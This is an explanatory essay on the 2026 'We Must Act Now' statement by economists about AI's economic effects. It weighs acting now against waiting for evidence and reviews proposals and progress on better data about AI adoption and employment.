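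On July 13, 2026, a group of economists and AI researchers released a statement called "We Must Act Now". The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now* (2026) names Erik Brynjolfsson, Ajay Agrawal, Anton Korinek and Tom Cunningham as its organizers. More than 200 people had signed the statement, including 16 Nobel laureates, and two days later it had nearly 2,000 signatories. Axios' *Top economists issue warning on AI's implications* (2026) lists signatories from the political left and right, including Paul Krugman and Niall Ferguson.

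ABC News' *Economists say 'we must act now' on AI's economic impact* (2026) reproduces most of the four-sentence statement. The signatories warn that AI may become far more powerful within ten years and could transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, and much faster. They mention large-scale job losses and major gains in living standards, and want leaders to build "incentives, guardrails, and institutions" that steer AI toward complementing people.

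Their argument depends on where AI is heading, so small effects to date don't refute it. Korinek told Lichtenberg (2026) that "we are driving in the fog". If serious harm could come suddenly, this uncertainty is a good reason to slow down before there is evidence of harm.

Some signatories work at AI companies. A commentary in Silicon Canals notes that they may see capability trends more clearly than outsiders, but that their employers have strong incentives to sell those capabilities. It suggests taking the statement seriously without treating the signatures as proof, and calls for data on deployment, hiring, wages and productivity.

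There is also a reasonable case for waiting. Economists don't agree even on the direction of AI's effect on jobs. In a Wall Street Journal survey of 16 leading economists a month earlier, half expected no net change, five expected a net loss and three a net gain, according to beSpacific's *We Must Act Now* (2026). Early estimates can also be badly off. One of the first payroll estimates for young workers later shrank by more than half, and a government that had designed a retraining program around those first estimates might have trained people for the wrong jobs. Carbonara and Santarelli conclude that the lack of consensus calls for prudence and policies that can adapt to new evidence.

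Whether a government should wait for better evidence before acting depends largely on how fast AI changes the economy and how easily the government can undo a mistake. Waiting three years does little harm if the change takes forty years, but a lot if it takes ten and reforming unemployment insurance takes five. There is also more reason to wait before introducing a new tax than before adding a survey question, because the tax is harder to reverse.

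Waiting doesn't guarantee better evidence, either. Goldschlag points out that the longer a firm uses AI, the harder it becomes for managers to separate AI's effects from those of other changes they made. METR found that control groups are also disappearing. Researchers could learn some things now that they won't be able to learn later, so collecting better data makes sense whichever side is right.

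### Better data, and what has started

Goldschlag makes eleven proposals for American statistics, most of which build on existing surveys and records. The table lists some of them and the progress made on each.

| Proposal | Progress |
|---|---|
| Ask businesses about AI in detail every year | The Census Bureau has run two special sets of questions, in 2023–24 and 2025–26 |
| Add occupations to the national employment records | Washington State already requires employers to report them, and researchers have extracted occupations from tax returns |
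| Link firms' AI use to their employment records | Proposed |
| Ask employers how many hires and layoffs are due to AI | A bipartisan group of senators has asked for this |
| Standardize the usage data that AI companies publish | Anthropic and OpenAI publish analyses, but without a common method |
| Identify new AI businesses from their registrations | Researchers have built a prototype |

The second and third proposals would probably help most. The Census Bureau already combines the states' unemployment insurance records into quarterly figures on hiring, departures and earnings, with a lag of about nine months. The records cover millions of workers but don't include their occupations. If they did, and if they were linked to the business surveys' data on AI use, researchers could see whether firms that adopted AI hired fewer young programmers than firms that didn't. They would no longer have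 to guess who uses AI from exposure scores, or rely on data from one payroll company's clients.

A study by Stevens, which Goldschlag cites, illustrates what linked data can do. Stevens used records from Ramp, an expense-management company, to compare what the same firms spent on AI and on online freelancers. Firms that had relied more on freelance platforms cut that spending as they spent more on AI. But Ramp's customers are not typical businesses, so a link to national records would be better.

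The Census Bureau also planned to ask about spending on AI in the 2025 round of another annual survey. By mid-2026 it had published only that survey's 2023 data, so the answers may take a long time to appear. In May 2026 Equitable Growth knew of several bills in Congress that would start planning for detailed, real-time data on AI, but it knew of no concrete action. In 2026 the OECD also surveyed employers about AI.

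One review, AutoAnalysis, already updates itself, and others are updated by hand. Equitable Growth adds papers to its database every quarter. Alex Imas revised his survey's conclusion in March 2026, when new national data persuaded him that AI's productivity gains were starting to show in the aggregate figures. Updating a review can avoid delays like the five months between Maier and colleagues' search and publication, but it can't shorten the two years between Alibaba's experiment and the paper about it.
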